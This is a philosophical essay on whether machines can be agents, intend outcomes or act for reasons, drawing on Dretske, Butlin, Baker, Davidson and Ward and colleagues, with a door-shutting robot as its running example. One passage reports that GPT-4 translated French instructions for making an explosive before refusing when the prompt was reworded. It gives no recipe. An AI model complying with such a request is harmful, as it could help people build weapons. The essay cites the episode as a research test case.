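In a 1999 article, "Machines, plants and animals", Dretske used the distinction to say where agency begins. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature and turns on the heater. The scarlet gilia, a wildflower, changes colour at the height of summer, so it must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change. The bird has a state that tracks red pellets and makes it peck. All three internal states produce appropriate responses, but Dretske counted only the bird's response as an action, because the bird's own experience linked its state to pecking. An engineer linked the thermostat's state to the heater, and natural selection linked the flower's state to its colour.

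Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the link between what a robot represents and what it does must come from learning rather than evolution or design. One reply is that otherwise we would have to call thermostats and plants agents. Butlin admits that this reply is unsatisfying, and suggests that agents may also need some independence from what their designers knew.

Grundy defends the requirement with the case of Jed, a boy in Iowa who was born with a severe fear of heights and has never been more than a few feet off the ground. When he goes up a skyscraper for his fifteenth birthday, he trembles and his knees go weak. He trembles because primates fell from heights for millions of years, not because of anything that has happened in his own life. Grundy calls this a reflex, like a dog's walking in circles on a carpet to flatten grass that isn't there.

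That is believable about trembling, which nobody does on purpose, but harder to believe about a newborn foal that gets up and makes its way to its mother. The foal can't have learned much in an hour, yet it seems to be trying to get somewhere.

Dretske also has to explain why the wired robot is different if the engineer connected its detector because she noticed that it came on for open doors. In that case, what the detector signals also explains the connection. He would answer that it explains the connection only through the engineer, so the reason for the push is hers. That seems right for a single connection.

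It is also unclear how much a robot has to learn. In 1990 Grundy helped to program Flakey, a real robot at SRI International that could follow walls using sonar. He chose by trial and error how close it should come to a wall and how sharply it should turn. He could have let Flakey adjust these numbers itself by counting how often it hit the wall or lost it. But he thinks Dretske would call this habituation, because the robot would change its settings and not its approach. The trained door robot seems to have done more, because it has a response it didn't have before. But that response also came from changing a number, by raising the strength of a connection from zero.

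In 1993 Dretske claimed that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial could be the product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* had mentioned artificial networks that learn. The trained robot is a plain counterexample to the premise, since the engineer made the robot but it acquired the connection through training.

### Two ways to train a robot

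Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential program from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, in which a program produces an answer and then gets the correct one to compare with its own. After enough training, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and the pattern produces the answer "panda" because it correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

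Suppose we train a door robot in the same way, with photographs that someone has labelled "open" or "shut". It sees a photograph of a half-open door and gives "open" a probability of 0.6. This photograph is labelled "open", so the training program adjusts the robot's connections slightly to raise that probability next time. The feedback includes the right answer, and the robot's answers don't affect which photograph it sees next.

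In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the robot gets only a score, and what it does now affects the situation it faces next. Suppose a chair stands between the robot and the open door. If the robot stays put, it earns 2 points for saving power, and the run ends. If it goes round the chair, it earns nothing but reaches the door, where a push earns 10 points and ends the run. In a method called Q-learning, the robot keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total points it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates an error,

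*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

and moves its estimate in that direction. Here *R* is the score it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later points count for less. Let γ be 0.9, start the estimates at 0, and let each correction cover half the error. If the robot happens to go round the chair on its first three runs, its estimates change like this:

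| After run | Going round the chair | Pushing the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first run, the estimate for going round stays at 0, because the robot doesn't yet expect any points at the door. Pushing the door earns 10 points, so the estimate for pushing rises to 5. On the second run, going round leads to the door, where the robot now expects 5 points. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for going round rises to 2.25, already more than the 2 points for staying put. With more runs, the estimates approach 9 for going round and 10 for pushing. The robot has learned to go round, which earns no points itself, because it can then push the door.

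Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and defines agency by it. On his view, something is an agent if and only if learning has shaped some of its responses, and that learning was sensitive to how its outputs change what it encounters next and worked to increase some kind of feedback over a series of steps. AlexNet has a function, but so does a heart, and neither is an agent. A robot programmed to run a particular maze efficiently isn't an agent either, because it never learned to take the useful steps it takes. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best also fails to qualify, because its choices never change its situation.

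This has an awkward result for the trained robot described at the start. It was rewarded as soon as a push shut the door, so it may have learned only which movement brings an immediate reward, much as the slot-machine program does. Dretske's bird may be in the same position, at least for the pellets in front of it. Butlin could say that their learning was capable of more, but he also says that an output is an action only if the right kind of process produced it.

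His view gives a clear verdict on another pair of robots. An engineer records what the robot that learned to go round the chair does in every situation, and then uses supervised learning to train a mimic to do the same. The two robots respond identically to everything. Butlin holds that only the original is an agent, because the mimic's training never took account of where its movements lead. Going round the chair is useful to the mimic as well, but this influenced the mimic only by way of the examples it copied. (He denied in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, for a similar reason.)

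Engineers often switch off a robot's learning before they put it to use. Butlin thinks the robot is still an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does. Kenton and colleagues, who ask whether a system would adapt, usually attribute the agency to the finished system together with the process that trained it. This disagreement makes no difference on an ordinary day in the office. But if someone rehangs the door so that it opens the other way, the robot will keep pushing, and Butlin has to say that it is still acting, though not very well.

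### Looking ahead

The robot in the example has stored a value of 9 points for going round the chair, but it has no record of why. Other robots learn a model of their surroundings that records what each action leads to, and they search this model before they move. Such a robot works out that going round leads to the door, that a push there shuts the door, and that a shut door is worth 10 points. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that ordinary reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that systems which search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

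The two robots behave differently when the points change. Suppose a shut door is now worth only 1 point. Once its records include the new score, the searching robot calculates that going round is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, less than the 2 points for staying, so it stays. The other robot has to lower its old estimates gradually and, with the same numbers as before, goes round the chair six more times before it stops.

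Searching ahead also helps with another of Ludwig's objections to Dretske. The same belief can lead to different actions, depending on what else a person believes and wants. Anna's belief that the door is open can make her shut it, walk through it or lower her voice. But on Dretske's account, a belief gets its content by coming to cause one kind of movement, so the content can't explain the others. The trained robot's detector does only one thing. A robot that searches ahead comes closer to Anna, because the same record of an open door can lead to a push or a detour, depending on what currently earns points.

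But the better this answer works, the less the robot's past seems to matter, because a calculation the robot made a moment ago now largely explains the push. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes a view of this sort, on which the essential property of agency is the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. This view would probably exclude a robot that has only a list of estimates. Butlin argues that relying only on present reasoning fails to distinguish AlexNet from a program that has learned to play Atari games by reinforcement, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But someone who cares about acting for reasons, rather than about agency in the most minimal sense, may be content to exclude both.

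### A duplicate with no past

Suppose lightning strikes a heap of spare parts and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of the trained robot. The duplicate rolls to the door and pushes it shut. On Dretske's account, the duplicate's detector represents nothing, because the duplicate has never learned anything, and the duplicate has no reason for pushing the door.

Ludwig puts the objection in terms of people. If you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still say that she opened the window because she wanted fresh air, and you would be even surer if the person were you. When we ask for someone's reasons, he thinks, we aren't asking about her distant past. Butlin, by contrast, accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged by chance from a swamp would not at first be an agent. Grundy reports that David Papineau, who holds a similar theory,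 thinks "we ought to change our intuitions" about such cases. Grundy points out that we could do that only if we already had good grounds for the theory.

Grundy looks for those grounds in an analogy with tools. Archaeologists who dig up a spoon-shaped piece of metal can't tell from its shape whether it was a spoon or a very small shovel, because that depends on what people made or used it for. If representing is a function, it may depend on history in the same way. The analogy makes the theory less strange, but a small shovel exactly like a spoon will get soup to your mouth just as well, and we can explain how without knowing what it was for. The duplicate's lack of a past may be equally irrelevant to explaining why it pushed the door.

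If the duplicate's learning is switched on, its condition need not last. Butlin says that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. A duplicate of Anna might therefore have no reasons for anything at noon and a few by evening. Gaining reasons this way is odd, but many changes are gradual, and it is harder to accept that the duplicate has no reasons at noon.

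### A learned link, copied

Grundy considers four versions of the robot Flakey: one that has learned, one that came together by cosmic accident, one that a scientist copied from the learner, and one that she built directly to the same design. He concludes that only the learner represents anything. Robots don't come together by accident, but engineers copy them all the time. An engineer who had spent a month training one door robot would copy its settings to the next thousand rather than spend another month training each one.

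The copy gives Grundy the most trouble. If someone deliberately copies a spoon, the result is a spoon, so by the argument from tools, the copied Flakey should have whatever functions the original had. But a person can also make a spoon without copying one. By the same argument, the Flakey that the scientist built directly would also represent things, without needing to learn. To avoid this, Grundy uses John Searle's thought experiment about a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for matching characters. The answers mean something to the people outside, but not to him. Grundy thinks the copied robot is in the same position until it begins to learn for itself.

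This is a serious drawback, because if the trained robot's computer burned out and the engineer loaded its saved settings into a new one, the repaired robot would no longer have its reasons for shutting doors.

A better way to distinguish the copy from the wired robot is by what the engineer needs to know to make each one. She could set the wired robot's connection only because she knew what the detector signals, but she can copy the trained robot's file without knowing what any number in it does. The copy's connection exists because the original's detector came on when doors were open, not because anyone understood what the detector signals.

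But the scarlet gilia's flowers also change colour because a state in its ancestors tracked the season, and nobody had to understand that either. If a past correlation in one robot can give another robot a reason, Dretske can't dismiss the flower on the ground that the relevant correlation occurred in its ancestors. Butlin can reply that the copy's history includes learning of the right kind and the flower's doesn't. But he writes of a process that the system itself has undergone, so whether the copy qualifies depends on whether we count it as a new system or as the old one in a new body. For a program that can move between computers, there may be no deep answer to that question.

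List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test that avoids these puzzles. We should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. Since the learner, the copy and the duplicate behave alike and work alike, they would presumably all pass or all fail. History still matters on this approach, but as evidence. We would expect a month of training to produce a robot worth describing in this way, and we wouldn't expect it of lightning. (Some philosophers also make the right history a condition of responsibility, which is a further question.)

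### Reasons why and reasons for which

All these accounts are attempts to identify the right cause of the push. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives grounds for doubting that this is enough. He agrees that a robot's programming and surroundings are the structuring and triggering causes of its behaviour, and reasons why it behaves as it does. But a reason why someone acts may not be a reason for which she acts. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, oversleeping explains your absence, but it wasn't your reason for staying away. If you see a doctor because you keep oversleeping, the oversleeping is your reason for going. Sandis asks whether robots can act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do.

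The month of rewards is a reason why the trained robot pushes, but it could hardly be the robot's ground for pushing, since the robot keeps no record of it. The open door is a better candidate. But Anna can treat the draught as a reason to shut the door and the hand as a reason not to, whereas for the trained robot nothing counts against pushing, and it pushes whenever its detector is on. Dretske's conditions leave open the possibility that the open door explains the push only as oversleeping explains a missed lecture, without being the robot's ground for it.

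The robot that searches ahead is harder to dismiss. It compares 9 points with 2, and if it has learned that crushing a hand loses 50 points, it will stop when it detects fingers in the gap. Something in the robot then functions as a consideration against pushing. A sceptic can say that a number that changes a choice is only a cause, and that the robot doesn't take anything to count in favour of an action. The sceptic then has to say what the robot lacks. One answer is consciousness, but Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) argues that neither action nor responsiveness to moral reasons requires it. Another is the ability to ask whether 50 points is the right penalty for crushing a hand. The robot lacks that ability, but so does the three-year-old who slams the door, and she still seems to have reasons for slamming it.

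Sandis has also defended a more radical view. According to the encyclopedia entry *Constantine Sandis*, he argued in a 2012 book that the reasons for which we act can't in themselves explain why any action occurs. If so, Dretske was trying to use reasons to explain something they don't explain even in people, and no discovery about what caused the push could show that the robot had acted on a reason. Someone who holds this view still needs to answer Davidson's question about Anna, who had two reasons to shut the door and acted on only one.

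A robot can weigh considerations and still decide nothing in advance. It can recalculate at every step and turn back halfway to the door if the points change. When Anna decides in the morning to shut the door at noon, she treats the matter as settled and plans the rest of her day around it.

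## Whether a machine can form an intention

At nine in the morning, the robot puts "shut the office door" on its schedule for noon. When someone asks it to deliver a parcel at noon, it offers half past twelve instead. At eleven it charges its battery so it will have enough power to push. At noon it rolls to the door and pushes it, crushing two of someone's fingers.

It is natural to say that the robot spent three hours intending to shut the door before going near it. Philosophers distinguish an intention for the future, like this one, from the intention with which someone acts, which is what she is trying to achieve by what she is doing now. Davidson holds that every action is intentional under some description. If he is right, and machines can't have intentions of either kind, then they can't act at all.

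### Baker's argument

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued for exactly that conclusion from three premises:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

Baker treats it as true by definition that agents can form intentions. She relies on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda for the link between intentions and the first person. He held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, and endorse, a thought of the form "I shall do A". The thought need not be in words, but it has to be about oneself as oneself. For example, Anna's intention to shut the door isn't a thought about the tallest woman in the office, even if she is that woman.

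Oedipus, for example, orders a search for the killer of Laius without knowing that he killed Laius himself. The man he is thinking about is himself, but he isn't thinking "I did it", and he would behave very differently if he were.

A person's own name can't replace "I" either. In Baker's example, a millionaire called J. Johnson loses his memory after kidnappers hit him on the head, and he later reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and, at about the same time, reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is rich and that J. Johnson isn't. Since he can hold either belief without the other, believing that he himself is rich is different from believing that J. Johnson is rich.

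This much is convincing, but it is harder to show that machines can't have first-person beliefs. Baker says that when a computer prints "I", the word is only another name for the computer, as it was for SHRDLU, an early program that held typed conversations. When Smith complains "I have heartburn", she may be wrong about what is happening in her chest, but nobody could correct her by saying that the heartburn is Ralph's. A computer could make that sort of mistake by answering correctly about itself when it used its name, but answering as if it were a different computer whenever it had to use "I".

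But this shows only that some machine could misuse the word. Young children sometimes mix up "I" and "you", and nobody concludes that they will never have first-person thoughts.

Baker also claims that a machine, like a self-defrosting refrigerator, has no difference between scanning itself and scanning a unit that happens to be itself. A robot version of Oedipus suggests otherwise. Suppose the building's computer tells every robot that unit 7 is blocking the fire exit. The door robot is unit 7, but its memory doesn't include that fact, so it waits for unit 7 to move. Once someone enters its number, it moves. To explain why it waited, we have to say that it had information about itself but didn't use it as information about itself. Baker could reply that the robot has no thoughts about anything. But she had granted, for the sake of argument, that machines have thoughts in a weak sense, as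 internal states with content.

Baker also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he didn't realise that he had killed Laius. Baker concludes that no rule takes people from facts about someone to the belief "that's me". She adds that any inference to a first-person belief seems to need another first-person belief as a premise, so a machine that started with none could never infer its first.

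That may well be true of inference, but babies develop a first-person perspective by growing up, not by inferring it. A program determines how a machine works rather than giving it premises to reason from, so it might produce a first-person perspective without the machine ever inferring that it has one. In *Baker's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Berkich similarly points out that machines can pick up information their programmers never had, as some of his toy cars did. He therefore asks whether a first-person perspective could result from a series of small, precise steps, even if a programmer couldn't write one directly. Berkich admits that nobody has "the slightest clue" about this, and he gives Baker the benefit of the doubt because the question is part of the problem of machine consciousness, which looks intractable.

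### Acting without thinking "I"

Berkich's main reply, in *Machine Intentions*, avoids that problem by denying that intentions require such a perspective. Davidson's account requires only a desire and a belief that cause the movement in the right way, not a thought about "I".

Baker could object that the belief is implicitly first-personal, because Anna has to believe that she herself will stop the draught by pushing. Berkich replies that this belief has two readings. On the stronger reading, Anna thinks of herself as "I", which requires a concept of herself. On the weaker reading, the belief is about the person who is in fact Anna, and she needs only some way of representing herself, which might be as simple as the dot that marks a robot's position on its own map. Berkich thinks the weaker reading is enough for an intention.

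Berkich supports this with the example of a caveman called Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and climbs a tree. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger", the delay would probably kill him. He concludes that Baker's requirement would rule out many intentions that people plainly have.

This isn't entirely fair to Baker, who said that intending is a disposition and need not involve words. Having a disposition takes no time, so Thog could have this one while he climbs. A toddler who pushes a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits is a better example, because she may not be able to think of herself as herself, however long we give her. She still seems to push the chair with an intention.

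Berkich's example is the pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control chose their destinations, but the rovers worked out the routes on the spot by mapping the ground and comparing possible paths for obstacles and slopes. Berkich calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort", and thinks it comes closer to Davidson's model even though the rovers had no irreducible first-person perspective. Mission control's role isn't a serious objection, because if Anna gets up to shut the door at her manager's request, she still intends to shut it.

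The rovers also weaken Baker's argument about Smith's heartburn. To use a map, a rover has to keep track of where it is. If its wheels slip in loose sand, it may be wrong about its position, but it won't be wrong about whose position it is, because it never has to pick itself out from other rovers. It uses the position to steer its own wheels. Someone could feed it another rover's position by mistake, but someone could in principle also connect Smith's brain to Ralph's stomach. So a machine can have something like Smith's protection from error without any concept of "I".

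It is still an open question whether the rovers had real desires or beliefs, and Berkich accepts that someone would have to show that a computer can have them. Without that, the rovers show that Davidson's account doesn't exclude machines, but not that any machine satisfies it.

### Baker's later view

Baker herself came to think that the first-person perspective has two stages. Her *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective* describes the rudimentary stage as a conscious subject's capacity to perceive things and interact with them from where it is. Human babies have this capacity, as do dogs, cows and horses. A baby shows it by drawing back from a looming figure. The robust stage is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, which requires a language. An adult shows this ability when making a will.

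A dog can reason practically from its own point of view. Baker, quoted in *Machine Intentions*, spells out this reasoning as "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The reasoning doesn't have to mention the dog, because "over there" already means a place relative to the dog.

On this later view, a creature at the rudimentary stage can do things intentionally, so the 1981 premise that agents need the thought "I shall do A" no longer holds for every agent. The change is smaller than it looks, because Baker had already allowed in the 1981 paper that dogs do things intentionally in some sense, while denying that they are agents in the way people are. She also concluded there that machines, lacking "I" thoughts, are incapable of "intentional behavior of any kind", but this doesn't follow if dogs can do things intentionally without such thoughts.

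Baker would still deny that the door robot qualifies, even though we could describe it as reasoning "want door shut; door is over there; so, push over there". The rudimentary stage also requires consciousness, as she makes explicit in *Human Persons as Social Entities*. Her objection would now be that the robot has no conscious point of view from which the door is "over there", rather than that it can't think "I". This objection is harder to test, and the Oedipus example doesn't support it, because Oedipus was conscious all along.

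Baker argues that we need to attribute states like wanting to dogs, because otherwise we could not reasonably explain why a dog keeps fetching a stick. Someone could say the same about a robot that goes round chairs to reach a door. She would presumably answer that we can explain the robot's behaviour by its program instead. That is a good answer for a robot that someone programmed by hand, but a less satisfying one for a robot that learned by trial and error, if nobody can follow what it learned.

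On the later view, planning also requires more than intentional movement does. Baker lists conceiving of oneself as having a future, some of it "accessible to intention", among the abilities that depend on the robust stage. A dog can dig with the intention of getting a bone, but on this view it probably can't intend at nine o'clock to dig at noon. The same would apply to the robot's schedule, even if the robot were conscious.

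### Calculating what an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts. Informally, an agent that chose one action over another intended to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed that outcome. For example, someone who waters her plants, but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, intends to make them grow. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or the first person.

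Suppose that a shut door is worth 10 to the robot, pushing costs it 1, and an injury counts for nothing. The robot can push or wait. If it pushes, the door shuts on someone's hand, and the robot gets 10 − 1 + 0 = 9. If it waits, nothing happens and it gets 0. To find out what it intends by pushing, we guarantee one outcome at a time and check whether

value of pushing ≤ value of waiting with the outcome guaranteed.

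| Outcome guaranteed if the robot waits | Value of waiting | Value of pushing | At least as good to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | No |
| The door shuts | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| The hand gets crushed | 0 | 9 | No |
| Both | 10 | 9 | Yes |

If the door were going to shut anyway, the robot would do better to wait, so it intends to shut the door. If the hand were going to be crushed anyway but the door would stay open, the robot would still do better to push, so it doesn't intend the injury. Guaranteeing both outcomes also makes waiting at least as good as pushing, but Ward and colleagues require the smallest set of outcomes that has this effect. The shut door is enough by itself, so the injury is left out of the set and doesn't count as intended.

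They look at sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons at once. Suppose the robot doesn't care about the door itself, but gets 5 for stopping a draught and 5 for keeping out noise. Pushing is again worth 9. If only one of these outcomes is guaranteed, waiting is worth 5, and the robot still prefers to push. If both are guaranteed, waiting is worth 10 and the robot prefers to wait, so it intends both outcomes when it pushes.

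The definition also covers means to an end. Suppose a crushed hand is worth 10 to the robot and a shut door is worth nothing in itself. Waiting would be worth 10 if the hand were going to be crushed anyway. It would also be worth 10 if the door were going to shut anyway, because the hand is in the gap. This robot therefore intends both to injure the person and to shut the door as a means of doing so, although it makes the same push as the robot that valued only a shut door.

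A robot can dislike an injury, know that it will happen, and still not intend it. Suppose an injury is worth −5. Pushing is then worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, while waiting is worth −5 if the injury is guaranteed anyway. The robot would still push in that case, so it is not pushing in order to hurt anyone.

A court might see this differently. Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, distinguishes direct intent, aiming at a result, from oblique intent. In English murder cases, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he knew his actions were virtually certain to cause it, even if he wasn't aiming at it. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. By Ashton's definition, a robot that knows the hand is in the gap and pushes anyway obliquely intends the injury, whether it scores an injury as −5 or 0.

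"Counts for nothing" could also mean that the robot has no way of representing a hand. In that case the robot doesn't know about the injury and doesn't intend it, even obliquely. Ashton points out that this could reward bad design, because a company might protect itself by building machines that can't foresee the harm they do. He thinks courts may have to apply an objective standard of intent to machines, or accept that machines of some designs never intend to break the law.

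### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation depends on what the robot could have done instead, what it believes would follow, and how much it values each result. In the example, we chose the numbers 10 and 1. An engineer who wrote such numbers into a program could look them up, but a trained robot may not contain any. Ward and colleagues assume that the agent has a model of causes and effects and a set of values, and work out its intentions from those. They don't try to show that a given machine has beliefs or values.

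The definition also barely distinguishes the robot with the noon schedule from one that recalculates every second and happens to reach the door at noon, since both push in order to shut the door. Ward and colleagues say they capture commitment by assessing an agent's whole policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, instead of one movement. But a policy can include giving up on the door as soon as a slightly better errand comes up, and someone who behaved like that would hardly have settled on anything at nine o'clock.

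### Estimating intentions from behaviour

Because a machine's beliefs and values are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a test that uses only its behaviour. We arrange for an outcome to happen whatever the machine does, and see whether the machine acts differently. If the robot stays where it is when a colleague is about to shut the door, it was probably pushing in order to shut the door. If we put a rubber hand in the gap, arrange for it to be crushed whatever the robot does, and the robot pushes as before, it wasn't pushing in order to crush the hand. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the calculation if the agent would choose the best policy after any such change, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

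Ward and colleagues apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. On those levels, a program trained on the standard version and one trained with coins in many places would both have seemed to be pursuing the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the first program, it still ran to the end. Guaranteeing it the coin did not change what it did, so it had not been running in order to get the coin. The second program did change course, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

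The test can be too permissive, though. If the door is already shut, the reflex robot's sensor won't detect an edge and it won't push, so it appears to have been pushing in order to shut the door, even though it can't get round a chair. Ward and colleagues accept that their test could lead us to attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. They say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent, and the reflex robot fits that description badly.

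A change in behaviour can be ambiguous as well. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence would have done more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, which was all it was meant to do.

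Investigators often have only one incident to work from. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes measuring how much a machine could have influenced whether an event happened, and how close its choices came to making that event as likely as possible. If both are high, that is some evidence that the machine intended the event. A single incident can still mislead, because the push that was best for shutting the door was also best for crushing the hand. The method therefore generates variations on the incident. If the robot pushes just as readily in the variations where the gap is empty, it probably didn't intend the injury.

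A follower of Baker could accept all these results and still deny that the robot intends anything. On this view, the results show which outcome the robot's movements serve, just as an experiment could show what a thermostat keeps constant, but only a conscious being can intend an outcome. For a plan made three hours ahead, she would also require the robot to think of the future as its own. Using "I" in its messages wouldn't show that it does, since, as Baker pointed out, a bottle of poison can carry a label that reads "Don't drink me".

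Baker also wouldn't accept that the robot made a promise when it told the parcel's owner "I'll be there at half past twelve", though the owner can still plan her lunch around that time. Baker held that promising is an intentional act, so a machine without intentions can't promise.

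## Whether the intention caused the movement in the right way

The robot stands in front of the open door, intending to shut it. Calculating how to push takes so much power that a circuit overheats. Before the robot has sent any command to its wheels, the overheated circuit sends them a burst of current. The robot lurches forward and shuts the door, crushing two of someone's fingers.

The robot intended to shut the door, and this intention caused a movement that shut it. But the robot doesn't seem to have acted, just as Anna didn't act when her sneeze knocked the door shut.

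Davidson described the original, human version of this case in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his grip to loosen, but he may never have chosen to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the right mental states cause the matching movement, but in a way that stops it from being an intentional action.

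Davidson doubted that it would help to suppose that the climber's reasons first caused a want to loosen his hold, which then made his hand open. We could still ask how that want made his hand open. Adding an intention doesn't solve the problem either. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, retells Frankfurt's story of a man at a party who has to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery to begin. When the time comes, he is so nervous that his hand trembles and the drink spills. He doesn't spill it intentionally, even though he intended to spill it.

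The causal theory therefore needs to explain what the right way is, which Davidson said he despaired of doing. He thought a full explanation would amount to a strict law about when people with certain attitudes always act, and he didn't believe there were such laws.

A robot's wiring diagram can show that the current took an unusual path to the wheels, but we still need a reason to think that this path, unlike other unusual ones, prevents the push from being an action. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that nature has no right or wrong ways of bringing things about. He compares this to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effects only in that nobody wants them.

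### Before and after the push

Now suppose the circuit doesn't fail and the robot drives forward as it intended, but its aim is off. It hits a bookcase, which topples against the door and shuts it. Davidson borrowed a similar case from Daniel Bennett, in which a gunman misses the man he is trying to kill by a wide margin, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample him.

The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, but the climber did nothing intentionally. Philosophers call the climber's case basic deviance because the causal chain goes wrong before there is a basic action, which is something an agent does directly rather than by doing something else. So the lurch makes us doubt that the robot acted, while the bookcase only makes us doubt that it shut the door intentionally.

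Whether the causal chain goes wrong inside or outside the body is less important. Keil quotes Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless remedy for nausea. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. This chain goes wrong inside his body, but only after he has acted.

We could rule out the bookcase example by requiring events to follow the agent's plan, but hardly anything happens exactly as planned. If a goalkeeper's touch slightly deflects a footballer's shot and the ball still goes in, the footballer has scored intentionally. Christoph Lumer suggests asking whether the agent would have acted the same way if she had known about the complication beforehand, and the footballer presumably would have.

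Lumer's test counts too many lucky results as intentional when the agent doesn't care about the means. We could run the test on a robot by adding the falling bookcase to its predictions and checking whether it still chooses the same movement. A robot that values only a shut door would, since the door shuts either way. A gunman who didn't care how his victim died would also fire again.

Appealing to plans is even less useful for ruling out basic deviance. The climber has no plan for how his fingers will open, so he doesn't depart from a plan when his nervousness makes them open.

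### Sensitivity to the plan

Peacocke and, later, John Bishop required the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends, so that if the intention had been slightly different, the movement would have differed to match. Suppose the robot can plan to push at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 metres per second. When it is working properly, it moves at the speed it planned, but the burst of current always moves it at 0.4. If it planned to push at 0.4, the lurch fits the plan, but the lurch would have been the same if the robot had planned either of the other speeds.

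In a related explanation of the climber case, Markus Schlosser argues that the content of the climber's intention doesn't explain the movement, because nervousness comes between the intention and the movement, and nervousness has no content. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that the content explains a good deal. The climber became nervous because he intended to drop someone, and an intention to have a drink after the climb would hardly have made him nervous. Similarly, a simpler plan might not have overheated the robot's circuit.

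This is a good objection to Schlosser's version, but finer comparisons still favour sensitivity. If the climber had intended to loosen his grip slightly, he would probably have lost it in the same way.

A movement's sensitivity to the plan is not enough to show that the intention caused it in the right way. Suppose a faster planned push makes the circuit hotter and the burst of current larger, so that the lurch always matches the planned speed. If the robot worked like this every day, engineers might regard this mechanism as the speed control rather than a fault. But if the match held only today, because of a chance combination of damaged parts, the push would still look like an accident.

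The requirement can also be too strict. *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Yashin, 2025) considers devices that turn brain activity into commands for a computer. If a device offers only a few fixed operations, a small change in what the user intends makes no difference to what the device does. A robot with only one speed would have the same problem. The natural remedy is to require only that choosing a different available movement would have produced a different movement.

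### Guiding the movement while it happens

*Objections to Davidson's early causal theory* (Speaks, 2004) explains that Frankfurt objected to causal theories because he found it implausible that an action should differ from a mere happening only in what came before it. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he proposed that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it happens.

A person can guide a movement without doing anything to it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Gravity moves the car, but he is guiding it because he is ready to intervene and can do so more or less effectively.

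The robot doesn't guide its lurch. The current bypassed its controls, so the robot couldn't have corrected the lurch if it had been about to miss the door. Suppose instead that the controls still work. The fault starts the robot rolling, and the robot detects that it is heading for the door at the speed it planned, so, like the coasting driver, it doesn't intervene. Frankfurt's view implies that the robot is acting from about the moment it could have stopped, even though a fault set it moving.

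An account based on guidance must also specify who is doing the guiding. Your pupils widen when the light fades, and they adjust to whatever would interfere with this. As Carter notes in discussing Frankfurt, widening your pupils isn't something you do, because you aren't the one guiding them. The robot might have a similar mechanism, a small circuit that keeps each wheel turning steadily on rough carpet. The circuit could keep making corrections throughout the lurch. To avoid counting these as the robot's guidance, we have to say which corrections belong to the robot and which belong only to a part of it. If we say that the robot's own corrections are those that serve its plan, the definition depends on intention again.

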